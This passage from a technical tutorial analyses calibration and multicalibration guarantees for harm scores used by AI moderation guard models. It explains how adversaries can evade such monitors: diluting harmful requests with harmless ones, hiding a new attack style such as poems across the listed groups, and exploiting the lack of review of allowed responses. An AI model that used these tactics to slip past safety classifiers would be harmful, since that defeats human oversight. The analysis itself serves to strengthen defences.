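| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.512 | 63.5% |

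Recalibration gave the lowest calibration error in both tests. With 100 classes, methods that include calibeating had the lowest Brier scores, but every added layer reduced classification accuracy. The label flips in the first test were random and unrelated to the scores, so they represent a sudden change in the data rather than an attack.

### When the raw score carries no information

Kuleshov and Ermon simulated an adversary. Their base classifier output random noise, and the adversary contradicted the layer's scores as in the Oakes–Dawid attack. The adversary presumably reacted to the layer's probabilities for each score and not to the score drawn, since no scorer can stay calibrated against an adversary that sees the drawn score. The layer soon became calibrated, but its predictions were not very accurate. Because the raw scores contained nothing useful, it did no better than an ordinary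 calibrator.

An attacker can create the same situation in one part of the score range. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 responses with a score of 0.1 were harmful, and a user added 400 more harmful responses to that group. A recalibration layer would gradually raise the group's score from 0.10 to about 0.36, the fraction of the 1,400 responses that are harmful. But the 900 harmless responses would get the same score as the 500 harmful ones, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.3 would go from allowing the whole group to blocking all of it.

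The correction lowers the Brier score on these cases from about 0.30 to 0.23. The remaining 0.23 is refinement, which no relabelling can reduce. If the layer could distinguish the 400 attack responses from the other 1,000, it could score them separately at 1 and 0.1, and the Brier score would fall to about 0.06, but that requires information about the cases that the raw score doesn't contain.

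## Calibration within groups of cases

Suppose a scorer gives 1,000 responses a score of 0.3. Half of them come from attackers and are harmful 60 percent of the time, and the other half come from ordinary users and are all harmless. In total, 300 of the 1,000 are harmful, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the score is wrong for both groups. It implies 150 harmful responses in each, but there are 300 among the attackers' responses and none among the ordinary users', and the two errors cancel in the total.

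An adversary who controls the mix of cases can keep the errors cancelling. If ordinary users send 700 cases that get this score instead of 500, the attacker can also send 700, which keeps the frequency of harm at 30 percent. The attacker can also add 500 harmless requests to the original 1,000 cases. This would lower the frequency to 300 in 1,500, or 20 percent, and a recalibration layer would then reduce the score of attacks that are still harmful 60 percent of the time.

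Errors can be even worse for small groups. Prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value, can be right for 95 percent of a population but wrong for every member of a group that makes up less than 5 percent of it (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, *Online Multivalid Learning*, 2021). Similarly, a constant score can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for a rare style of attack.

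### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018 for data from a fixed distribution. In the online version, a group is a function $g$ that equals 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others. The calibration error within the group counts only its members, and the multicalibration error is the largest of these errors:

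$$\text{error}(g)=\sum_v\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}g(x_t)\,(y_t-v)\Bigr|,\qquad \text{multicalibration error}=\max_{g}\ \text{error}(g),$$

where $x_t$ is the case in round $t$. In the opening example, the error is 0 for the group of all cases but 150 for the attackers and 150 for the ordinary users, so the multicalibration error is 150. Groups may overlap. A role-play request in Spanish belongs both to the role-play group and to the Spanish group, and its score has to work for both.

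Some groups depend only on the case, such as requests in Spanish, requests that contain code or requests from new accounts. Others also depend on the score, so $g(x_t,p_t)$ replaces $g(x_t)$. An example is the group of responses that a recalibration layer scores at least 0.2 higher than the guard model did. The scorer can determine whether a case belongs to a group of the first type before it chooses a score, but membership in a score-dependent group is determined only once the score is drawn.

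### One calibrator for each pattern of membership

Running a separate calibrator for each group doesn't work when groups overlap, because a Spanish role-play request would get two different scores. Foster and Kakade's *Calibration via Regression* describes a simple remedy, which is to run one calibrator for each combination of group memberships. With two groups there are four combinations: Spanish role-play, other Spanish requests, other role-play, and everything else. Each case has exactly one combination, so only one calibrator scores it. A group's calibration error is at most the sum of the errors on the combinations that make it up.

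With $|G|$ groups there can be $2^{|G|}$ combinations, which is 8 for three groups, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. The cases have to be shared among them. If each calibrator uses Foster's algorithm and the cases are spread evenly, the combined bound is

$$2^{|G|}\times 1.5\left(\frac{T}{2^{|G|}}\right)^{2/3}=1.5\,T^{2/3}\times 2^{|G|/3}.$$

For a million cases, the bound is 30,000 with three groups and about 151,000 with ten. With twenty groups it exceeds a million, which makes it useless. The bound is much lower if few combinations of groups occur. For example, twenty languages that never overlap produce only twenty combinations, which gives a bound of about 41,000.

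*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a scorer can't avoid the exponential dependence on the number of groups just by combining a few ready-made calibrators. Suppose each case has five yes-or-no features, and each of the 32 combinations has its own true risk. The scorer runs six calibrators, one for each feature and one for all cases, and may mix their proposals in any way, but those proposals don't depend on the features of the current case. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, the scorer's prediction falls in the right range with probability at most 6/32. When the number of groups grows like $\log T$, such a scorer's error can grow almost as fast as $T$ unless the number of calibrators grows exponentially with the number of groups.

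Foster and Kakade avoid the exponential growth by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their method predicts outcomes by regression on the group memberships and on its own current prediction. It needs no randomness, and it guarantees that total scores are close to total outcomes in each group. With ten groups and a million cases, the two totals differ by at most about 7,800 in a group of 100,000, or 0.078 per case. Comparing the totals within each group would expose the gap between attackers and ordinary users in the opening example. But overestimates at one score can still cancel underestimates at another within the same group.

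### Weighting the groups that have gone wrong

The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues achieves multicalibration with a single scorer. It divides the range of scores into $m$ buckets. For every pair of a group and a bucket, it keeps a tally $V$, the sum of outcomes minus scores for that group's cases in that bucket. A positive tally means the scores for those cases have been too low on average. Each round has four steps.

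1. The scorer sees the case and finds the groups that contain it.
2. For each of these groups and each bucket, it computes a weight $e^{\eta V}$ for "scores too low" and a weight $e^{-\eta V}$ for "scores too high", where $\eta$ is a small constant. It subtracts the second weight from the first and adds up the differences over the groups. The result is the bucket's net pressure, which is positive if the scores there have mostly been too low for cases like this one.
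3. If the pressure is positive in every bucket, the score is 1, and if it is negative in every bucket, the score is 0. Otherwise the scorer finds two neighbouring buckets whose pressures have opposite signs, or one of which has zero pressure. It draws one of the two, with probabilities that make the expected pressure zero.
4. Once it learns the outcome, it updates the tallies of the drawn bucket for all groups that contain the case.

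Suppose there are ten buckets and two groups, one containing all cases and the other only role-play requests. For about 18,000 cases, the recommended $\eta$ is 0.01. A role-play request arrives when the tallies are as follows.

| Bucket | Tally, role-play | Tally, all cases | Net pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | +100 | −40 | 2.35 − 0.82 = 1.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | −50 | −20 | −1.04 − 0.40 = −1.44 |

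The scorer draws the lower bucket with probability 1.44/(1.53 + 1.44), or about 0.49, and the upper one with probability 0.51. A request without role-play belongs only to the group of all cases, and both of that group's tallies are negative, so the scorer would look for a different pair of buckets. Two requests with the same raw score can therefore get different scores if they belong to different groups.

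The two possible scores are 0.6 and a number very slightly below it, which fall in adjacent buckets. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the draw determines which bucket's tallies change. Because the expected pressure is zero, the outcome has almost no effect on the expected weighted error, as in Foster's algorithm.

Foster's proof adds up the squares of the tallies. With many groups that sum would grow too fast, since one case can change a tally in every group. Gupta and colleagues add up the exponential weights instead. The sum starts at $2|G|m$ and grows in expectation by a factor of at most about $1+2\eta^2$ per round. No tally can exceed the logarithm of the sum divided by $\eta$, so with the best choice of $\eta$ the expected size of the largest tally is at most about

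$$2\sqrt{2T\ln(2|G|m)}.$$

With a million cases, 100 buckets and 100 groups, this is about 8,900. With 10,000 groups it is about 10,800, so extra groups reduce accuracy only slightly. They also add computing time, which grows with the number of groups that contain the case.

### From single buckets to the total error

Even if each tally is at most 8,900, a group's total error could reach 890,000 across 100 buckets. Using fewer buckets helps, but this approach still gives a total error of order $T^{3/4}$ for $T$ cases, or about 32,000 for a million, according to *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025).

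A finer bound comes from Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*. Their scorer can be unbiased on any list of events, where an event may depend on both the case and the score. The error on an event that occurs $n$ times is of order $\sqrt n$ instead of $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the events are the pairs of groups and buckets, a group's errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{mT}$, and the width of the buckets adds about $T/m$. This is the same trade-off as in Foster's algorithm, and with $m=T^{1/3}$ the multicalibration error is of order

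$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|},$$

up to other logarithmic factors. Ghuge and colleagues reached the same rate independently with a different algorithm. In their version the factor is $\sqrt{\log(6T|G|)}$, which for a million cases is about 4.5 with 100 groups and 5.0 with 10,000. Score-dependent groups don't worsen the rate of Noarov and colleagues.

Small groups get much less protection than the rate suggests. A total error of 10,000 is 1 percent of a million cases, but every score in a group of 5,000 cases could be wrong without exceeding that total. The finer bound depends on the group's size. For a group of 50,000 cases and ten buckets, it is about 700, or 0.014 per case, before rounding error and logarithmic factors. With 100 such groups, the logarithmic factor in the published bound is about 21, which raises the figure to 0.29 per case. Attack styles often have fewer than 50,000 cases, which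 makes the per-case bound weaker.

The worst case may also be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that starts with a single bucket and splits a bucket in two once the scorer has used it often enough for its width to contribute more error than chance. In each round, the scorer chooses probabilities for the buckets so that the expected weighted error, after an allowance for bucket width, is at most zero whether the outcome is 0 or 1. These two linear conditions always have a solution. The algorithm keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate in the worst case. Without groups, if the frequency of harm stays constant except for at most $J-1$ changes, the error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$ up to logarithmic factors. With nine changes in a million cases, $\sqrt{JT}$ is about 3,200, while $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

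### Three groups that make honesty expensive

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three score-dependent groups are enough to make it useless for a scorer to repair old errors with deliberately inaccurate scores. As a result, no scorer can guarantee an error smaller than order $T^{2/3}$.

As in the lower bound for recalibration, the true probabilities of harm cycle through a grid between 1/4 and 3/4, here with about $T^{1/3}$ values, and each case shows the scorer its true probability $x$. For a small margin $\eta$ (unrelated to the constant in the weights), the groups are:

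- *overshoot*, the cases with a score of at least $x+\eta$
- *undershoot*, the cases with a score of at most $x-\eta$
- *near-honest*, the cases with a score within $\eta$ of $x$

Suppose a scorer has given 0.50 to cases whose true probability is 0.50, and by chance 100 more of them were harmful than expected. To offset this excess, it then gives 0.50 to 5,000 cases whose true probability is 0.48. Each lowers the error at 0.50 by 0.02 on average, so the ordinary calibration error there falls to about zero. But the original cases are in the near-honest group, which still has an error of +100, and the 5,000 new cases are in the overshoot group, which now has an error of about −100.

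A scorer can't avoid calibration error by always staying near-honest, that is, within a small margin of the true probability. Suppose a million cases are spread evenly over 51 true probabilities, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.01, so that each occurs about 19,600 times. If the scorer announces each probability exactly, chance errors add up to about 2,700. With a margin of 0.001, near-honest scores for different probabilities never coincide, so their errors can't cancel. Adjusting every score by less than the margin removes at most 1,000 of the total, leaving at least about 1,700.

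Larger adjustments fall into the other two groups, overshoots and undershoots. Within each group, every case has an expected error of at least $\eta$ in the same direction. If half of the million cases fall outside the margin, the errors in the two groups add up to at least 500 in expectation, and at least half of that comes from one group. The proof also shows that the scorer doesn't gain enough by switching between honest and inaccurate scores based on its past errors. If it is near-honest on a constant fraction of the cases with a given probability, the expected chance error on those cases is still of order $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of cases with that probability.

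The adversary in this proof is oblivious, meaning it does not react to the scorer, and it gives the scorer the exact risk of each case. The difficulty therefore comes from chance and from the groups. The calibrators for combinations of group memberships do not help, because a case's group is unknown until the scorer has drawn the score.

### Groups that depend only on the case

If the number of case-only groups stays fixed as $T$ grows, using one calibrator per combination of groups achieves the same exponent as ordinary calibration, which can be slightly below 2/3. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that an exponent below 2/3 is no longer achievable with about $\log^3 T$ groups.

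Such groups can't detect an overshoot directly, so the proof combines many of them. Suppose there are four true probabilities, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A score of 0.35 is too high for the first and too low for the others, which gives the pattern + − − −. This pattern is half of

$$(+\,+\,-\,-)\;+\;(+\,-\,+\,-)\;+\;(+\,-\,-\,+)\;-\;(+\,+\,+\,+).$$

Each pattern in brackets corresponds to two groups, one for its plus signs and one for its minus signs. The last pattern needs only the group of all cases. If the scorer's errors are small in all these groups, they are small in the combination, which measures how far the scores are from the true probabilities. A scorer with a low multicalibration error must therefore give scores close to the true probabilities. To do this, it has to use many different scores, and chance errors accumulate at each.

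The outcomes in this proof are fractions, $x+1/4$ or $x-1/4$ with equal probability, not just 0 or 1. The bound is also weaker than $T^{2/3}$ by a factor of $\log^2T$, which is about 190 for a million cases. It determines the exponent for large $T$ but is of little use for estimating the error an operator should expect.

| Groups | Best known guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | slightly below $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
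| Fixed number, case only | slightly below $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| About $\log^3T$, case only | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms |
| Three, score-dependent | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms | $T^{2/3}$ |

Nobody knows the best rate for lists of case-only groups that grow with $T$ but more slowly than $\log^3T$.

### Attacks that no listed group captures

An operator can only define groups by features that it can compute from each case, such as language, role-play, encoded text or the age of the account, so it can't list "attackers" as a group without knowing who they are. Suppose the list contains English and Spanish requests, and attackers start writing their requests as poems. In each language, half of the cases scored 0.3 are poems, which are harmful 60 percent of the time, and the rest are harmless. Both groups then have a harm frequency of exactly 30 percent,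 so the multicalibration error is zero, although the poems are harmful twice as often as their score indicates. An adversary who knows the list can arrange this by spreading a new style evenly over the listed groups.

Longer lists allow fewer such attacks and reduce accuracy only slightly, because the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Ghuge and colleagues also cover infinite families, such as all weighted sums of $d$ features with bounded weights. But their method's running time grows like $T^{d/2}$, which is about $10^{30}$ steps for ten features and a million cases.

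No list can include every possible group. A million different cases form $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ groups, and with that many groups the error bound exceeds the number of cases. One of these groups contains exactly the harmful cases, and a scorer calibrated on it would have to give each of them a score of 1. The operator therefore has to decide which differences between cases matter before it knows what the next attack will look like. Once reviewers notice the poems, the operator can add a group for them, but this corrects only the scores of later cases.

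## What a calibrated score protects when decisions are made from it

An operator who blocks or allows responses according to their scores can make two kinds of mistake, and one may do far more harm than the other. A low calibration error limits the harm that results from treating the scores as accurate probabilities, but the limit gets weaker as the harms from the two mistakes become more unequal.

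### The cost threshold

Let $B$ be the cost of blocking a harmless response and $M$ the cost of a miss, which means letting a harmful response through. If a response is harmful with probability $p$, blocking it costs $(1-p)B$ on average and allowing it costs $pM$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\tau=\frac{B}{B+M}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 when $M=B$ and 0.01 when $M=99$ and $B=1$. In the second case, the operator blocks every response with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Gopalan and Hu apply the same rule to umbrellas. If carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, a person should carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. They point out that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold as someone who knows the true probabilities.

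A good Brier score does not justify this trust. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example that carries over to moderation. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a scorer gives each response either 0 or 1, correctly scoring 80 percent of the harmful ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones. Its Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of a scorer that always gives 0.5. With $M=9$ and $B=1$, an operator who follows the 0-or-1 scores loses 900 from 100 misses and 100 from 100 wrongful blocks, a total of 1,000. An operator who trusts the constant 0.5 blocks everything and loses only 500. The paper also proves that every other bounded proper loss has similar counterexamples, so replacing the Brier score with one of them doesn't solve the problem.

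### Why calibration limits regret

*Swap regret* is how much the operator could have saved in hindsight by replacing each action, wherever it was taken, with another. With two actions, this means allowing everything it blocked, blocking everything it allowed, or both. A *re-reading* of the score chooses an action separately for each score value, for example by allowing all cases scored 0.02 and blocking all cases scored 0.005. The best re-reading saves at least as much as the best swap of actions, so a limit on what re-readings can save also limits swap regret.

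The proof takes a few lines. Consider the $n$ cases with score $v$, and let $f$ be the fraction of them that turn out harmful. Allowing them all costs $nfM$ and blocking them all costs $n(1-f)B$. The difference is

$$nfM-n(1-f)B=(B+M)\,n\,(f-\tau).$$

If $v$ and $f$ are on the same side of $\tau$, the operator has already taken the cheaper action. If they are on opposite sides, $\tau$ lies between them, so $|f-\tau|\le|f-v|$ and the mistake costs at most $(B+M)\,n|f-v|$. But $n|f-v|$ is what these cases contribute to the calibration error. Adding up over all scores gives

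$$\text{swap regret}\;\le\;\text{saving from the best re-reading}\;\le\;(B+M)\times\text{calibration error}.$$

The argument requires no assumption about where the cases come from, so the inequality holds on every sequence, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary.

In the earlier example of ten cases, none of the five scored 0.2 were harmful and four of the five scored 0.6 were, so the calibration error was 2. With $B=1$ and $M=9$, the operator blocks all ten and incurs a loss of 6 from the harmless ones. Allowing the cases scored 0.2 would have reduced the loss by 5, which is within the bound of $10\times2=20$. The swap regret is zero because the operator blocked every case, so the only alternative it considers is allowing all ten, which would have given a loss of 36.

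A small calibration error therefore means that the operator could not have done much better by consistently reinterpreting the score, for example by doubling every score, moving the threshold or treating scores near 0.3 as safe. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "no regrets". It pairs it with "no surprises", which means that the operator's actual costs match the costs it expected from the scores. For the $n$ cases with score $v$, the expected and actual costs differ by $n|f-v|B$ if the operator blocks them and by $n|f-v|M$ if it allows them. The total difference is therefore at most the calibration error times the larger of $B$ and $M$, for any rule that bases decisions on the score alone.

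### When a miss costs much more than a wrongful block

Foster's algorithm with 100 buckets keeps the expected calibration error below 15,000 over a million cases. If the loss $M$ from allowing a harmful response and the loss $B$ from blocking a harmless one are both 1, the expected swap regret is at most 30,000, or 0.03 per case. With $M=99$ and $B=1$, the bound rises to 1,500,000. Blocking every response would give a total loss of at most 1,000,000, even if all of them were harmless, so the bound doesn't show that following the scores is better than ignoring them.

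The bound is smaller than the largest possible loss from blocking everything only if the average calibration error is below the threshold $\tau$. When $\tau = 0.01$, Foster's guarantee of $1.5\,T^{-1/3}$ falls below the threshold after about 3.4 million labelled cases. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that largest loss takes about 3.4 billion. A larger loss from a miss lowers $\tau$ and increases both numbers, so the guarantee is weaker for a given number of cases.

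The proof is pessimistic in that it counts every miscalibrated bucket toward the regret, although a bucket adds none if its score and its frequency of harm are on the same side of the threshold. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu give an example in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For a million cases, their example has 1,000 buckets of 1,000 cases each, and the frequency of harm in each bucket differs from the score by about 0.03. The calibration error is about 32,000, which allows a regret of 63,000 if either kind of wrong decision has a loss of 1. But only the roughly 60 buckets with scores within 0.03 of the threshold of 0.5 can lead to a wrong decision, and together they add at most about 4,000 to the regret.

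Foster's algorithm benefits from the same effect if the operator places a bucket edge at the threshold. With 100 buckets, the edge between buckets 1 and 2 is 0.01, so an operator with $M=99$ and $B=1$ allows only the cases in bucket 1. Its regret there is exactly 100 times over(1), if that tally is positive. The regret in each blocked bucket $i$ is at most $100/(i-1)$ times the positive part of under($i$), because a bucket with high scores can be far too high and still have more than 1 percent harmful cases. The squares of the positive tallies have an expected sum of at most $T$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

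$$\mathbb{E}[\text{swap regret}]\;\le\;100\,\sqrt T\,\sqrt{1+1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots}\;\approx\;163\,\sqrt T.$$

For a million cases this is 163,000, about a ninth of the general bound. But it still includes the factor $B+M$, which is 100 here. If a miss costs 999 and the operator uses 1,000 buckets to get a bucket edge at 0.001, the same calculation gives 1,630,000, which is again more than blocking everything could cost.

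### Scores for operators with unknown costs

A provider that sells scores to many operators doesn't know their costs and can't place a bucket edge at every threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure the regret of the worst-off operator. Acting on a score produces a cost that depends on the score and the outcome, and this cost is always a proper loss. They define

$$\text{U-calibration error}=\sup_{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^T\bigl[\ell(p_t,y_t)-\ell(\bar y,y_t)\bigr],$$

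where $\ell$ ranges over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1, and $\bar y$ is the overall frequency of harm. The comparison is with an operator who knows $\bar y$ in advance and takes the same action every time. Although there are infinitely many losses, operators with a single threshold and two actions are nearly the worst case. The largest regret among them, with costs scaled so that $B+M=2$, is at least half the U-calibration error.

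The U-calibration error is at most four times the calibration error, so any calibrated scorer keeps it small. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a randomised algorithm that, against an oblivious adversary, keeps the expected U-calibration error to order $\sqrt T$, below the lower bound of $T^{0.54389}$ for calibration error. This guarantee applies to losses of limited size, so it doesn't show the effect of unequal costs. An operator with $B=1$ and $M=99$ has to multiply the regret by 50, which raises it from 1,000 to 50,000 over a million cases, ignoring constants.

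U-calibration is a weak requirement because it compares an operator's results only with those of a single fixed action. Hu and Wu give an example in which half the cases are harmless and scored 0.25, and the other half are harmful and scored 0.75. The U-calibration error is zero, since no operator does worse with these scores than with a constant 0.5. Yet an operator with a threshold of 0.1 blocks every case, when allowing those scored 0.25 would have avoided every mistake.

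Their own measure, the *calibration decision loss* (CDL), detects this failure. It is the largest average saving that any operator could have made by replacing each score with the frequency of harm among the cases that received it:

$$\text{CDL}=\max_{U}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Bigl[U\bigl(a(f_{p_t}),y_t\bigr)-U\bigl(a(p_t),y_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $U$ is a payoff between 0 and 1, $a(p)$ is the best action for someone who believes $p$, and $f_{p_t}$ is the frequency of harm among cases with score $p_t$. The CDL is zero only for perfectly calibrated scores. It lies between the square of the average calibration error and twice that error.

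Hu and Wu achieve an expected CDL of order $\log T/\sqrt T$ with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm uses about $\sqrt T$ buckets, and their refined analysis of Noarov and colleagues' scorer shows that the frequency in a bucket with $n$ cases stays within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its score. The CDL stays low because only buckets near an operator's threshold matter, as in the example with 1,000 buckets. No scorer can do better than order $1/\sqrt T$, since fair coin tosses force a loss of that size. The advantage over ordinary calibration appears only in long sequences. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt T\log T$ is 13,800 for a million cases, while $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, and $\sqrt T\log T$ becomes smaller only after about 24 million cases.

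Both guarantees still require randomness. Suppose an operator considers both kinds of error equally bad and so blocks cases with scores of 1/2 or more. If the scores are predictable, the Oakes–Dawid adversary can make every decision wrong. The operator would have been right every time by doing the opposite, so the CDL is 1, the highest possible value. The better of always blocking and never blocking is wrong on at most half the cases, so the U-calibration error also grows in proportion to $T$.

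An operator can compute the CDL of a finished sequence with a limited number of scores, but Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate it for an arbitrary classifier on a fixed distribution. Estimation remains impossible when the comparison is restricted to smooth re-readings, but becomes possible when it is restricted to monotone ones, which never treat a higher score as less risky. For an operator who only blocks or allows, a monotone re-reading means moving the threshold. The operator can estimate how much this would reduce losses by calculating the total loss at every possible threshold on a labelled sample. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression, a standard method that fits the best monotone curve to labelled scores, produces a single re-reading that is close to the best monotone one for every bounded proper loss.

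### Smooth calibration and hard thresholds

The deterministic scorers described earlier keep the smooth calibration error small, but a small smooth error doesn't protect someone who acts on a sharp threshold. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who announces a 50.01 percent chance of rain on days that stay dry and 49.99 percent on days when it rains. Moving every forecast to 50 percent would make them perfectly calibrated, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent is wrong every day.

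The same thing can happen at a threshold of 0.01. Suppose 10,000 of a million responses are harmful. The scorer gives 0.0101 to half a million harmless responses and 0.0099 to the other half million, which include all the harmful ones. Changing every score to 0.01 would make the scores perfectly calibrated, so the calibration distance is at most 100, far below the 2,001 that Almost-One-Step-Ahead guarantees. With $B=1$ and $M=99$, the policies compare as follows.

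| Policy | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block scores above 0.01 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 1,490,000 |
| Block everything | 990,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Block scores below 0.01 | 490,000 | 0 | 490,000 |

Following the scores leads to a total loss 1,000,000 higher than the best re-reading of them. The ordinary calibration error is 10,100, so the bound of $(B+M)$ times that error is 1,010,000, which is 1% above the actual difference.

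The operator can reduce the damage by adding a small random amount, drawn uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, to each score before comparing it with the threshold. The probability of blocking then rises gradually from 0 at $\tau-\sigma$ to 1 at $\tau+\sigma$, with slope $1/(2\sigma)$, instead of jumping at $\tau$. This makes the decision a smooth function of the score, and the smooth calibration error, magnified by at most a factor of order $1/\sigma$, limits how far actual costs can depart from what the scores imply. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* proves that for bounded losses the average regret is at most of order

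$$\sigma+\frac{\text{average smooth calibration error}}{\sigma}.$$

The first term is the loss from deciding at random near the threshold. More noise increases this term and reduces the other, and the best $\sigma$ is close to the square root of the average smooth calibration error.

In the example, noise with $\sigma=0.005$ means that the operator blocks 51 percent of the responses scored 0.0101 and 49 percent of those scored 0.0099. Its expected cost falls from 1,490,000 to 1,000,000, about the same as for blocking everything. The reversed rule's cost is still much lower, at 490,000, because it uses a score difference of 0.0002 that the noise hides. This is consistent with the guarantee, which compares the operator only with re-readings of the noisy score. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* shows that no similar guarantee can hold against re-readings of the original score.

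Hartline and colleagues add noise to the scores using differential privacy, a technique that makes nearby inputs almost indistinguishable from the output. If the original scores have an average calibration distance of $\varepsilon$, the noisy scores have an average calibration error and a CDL of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, apart from a term of order $T^{-1/3}$ for rounding. They also prove that no method that adjusts the scores without seeing outcomes can guarantee less than about $\sqrt\varepsilon/8$. For Almost-One-Step-Ahead, $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/2}$, so the loss is of order $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 for a million cases. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* has since shown that no scorer can guarantee a much smaller $\varepsilon$, so $T^{-1/4}$ is the best rate that this two-step method can guarantee. Scorers designed for calibration error or CDL from the start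 have better rates.

Noise is a particular problem when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 0.01 and the average distance is 0.002, the recommended $\sigma$ is about 0.045, several times the threshold. The operator would then block 39 percent of responses with a score of 0 and allow one in six of those with a score of 0.04.

### Losses that calibration does not prevent

All these guarantees concern totals, so they don't protect any single case. Suppose an operator with a threshold of 0.01 allows 200,000 responses with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.005. The operator lets 1,000 harmful responses through, for a total loss of 99,000. Blocking all 200,000 would have produced a loss of 199,000, so the operator has no regret. Some of those misses may be far worse than others, but the proof assigns every miss the same loss $M$. An operator who expects some kinds of harm to be worse needs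 a separate score and threshold for each kind.

Calibration doesn't limit the number of misses either. The threshold rule balances misses against wrongful blocks, and the number of misses it allows grows with the traffic. An attacker can exploit this by diluting harmful requests with harmless ones, as described earlier. With 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, the calibrated score for the mixture is 1/101, just below 0.01, so the operator allows everything. The attacker must send 100 extra requests for each success, but the scores remain calibrated and the operator's regret remains zero.

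Swap regret also takes the sequence of cases as given. It measures how much a re-reading would have reduced the operator's losses on the cases that actually arrived. A re-reading that blocks more responses might have discouraged an adaptive attacker or led it to try something else, but swap regret doesn't count those effects.

Finally, regret compares the operator only with policies that use the same score. The constant score of 0.02 from earlier is calibrated but not sharp. Over a million responses, an operator who uses it with a threshold of 0.01 blocks everything and incurs a loss of 980,000 from wrongful blocks. No other policy based on this score does better, since allowing everything would result in a loss of 1,980,000. A reviewer who read the responses and judged them all correctly would incur no loss from mistakes. An operator who also uses information from outside the score needs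 a further guarantee. If the operator applies a stricter threshold to new accounts, for example, the bound on regret holds only if the scores are calibrated separately for new and established accounts.

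## When most outcomes are never labelled

Every guarantee so far assumes that the scorer learns the outcome of every case. In moderation, outcomes come from reviewers, who label a small share of the responses, often hours or days later and sometimes wrongly. A scorer can stay calibrated with few labels if it picks the cases to label at random, but its guarantee is much weaker. Over a million cases, Foster's algorithm keeps the average calibration error below 0.015 with full labels, while the corresponding bound with 1 percent of the cases labelled is about 0.11.

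### Reviewing only blocked responses

Suppose an operator labels the responses it blocks but never the ones it allows. Consider two versions of a sequence that differ only in $n$ cases that are certain to be allowed, which are all harmful in one version and all harmless in the other. The scorer never receives a label that differs between the versions, so it draws its scores with the same probabilities in both.

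Let $k$ of the $n$ cases have the score $v$, and let $A$ be the total of outcomes minus scores over the other cases with that score. The gap at $v$ is then

$$|A+k(1-v)|\ \text{ if the } k \text{ cases are harmful,}\qquad |A-kv|\ \text{ if they are harmless.}$$

The two numbers inside the absolute value bars differ by $k$, so the two gaps add up to at least $k$. Summed over all scores, the calibration errors of the two versions add up to at least $n$, so one of them is at least $n/2$. If 980,000 of a million responses always pass, no scorer can guarantee an error below 490,000.

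The missing labels still matter even if 980,000 harmful responses in a row are not a realistic threat. Suppose the operator knows that at most 1 percent of the allowed responses are harmful. By the same argument, we compare zero harmful responses with 9,800, and the guaranteed error can't be lower than 4,900. That is only 0.005 per case, but if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the 9,800 misses are about as bad as blocking everything. The operator also needs evidence for the 1 percent limit, which reviews of blocked responses can't provide. User reports aren't enough either, because someone who set out to get a harmful response has no reason to report it.

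The argument requires cases that are certain to pass. An operator can escape it by sometimes blocking a response that looks harmless, just to find out what it was. Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, after a learner who finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe an early result by Helmbold and colleagues. It starts from a rule that, with full labels, wrongly predicts 1 at most $M_+$ times and wrongly predicts 0 at most $M_-$ times. If the learner sees the label only after predicting 1, it can still keep its expected mistakes to

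$$M_++2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The second term comes from the learner sometimes overriding a prediction of 0. If it does so with probability $q$, it makes about $qT$ unnecessary predictions of 1, and it makes about $1/q$ errors before discovering each of the $M_-$ mistakes. The sum $qT+M_-/q$ is smallest at $q=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM_-}$. With $M_-=10$ and a million cases, this is about 6,300 errors.

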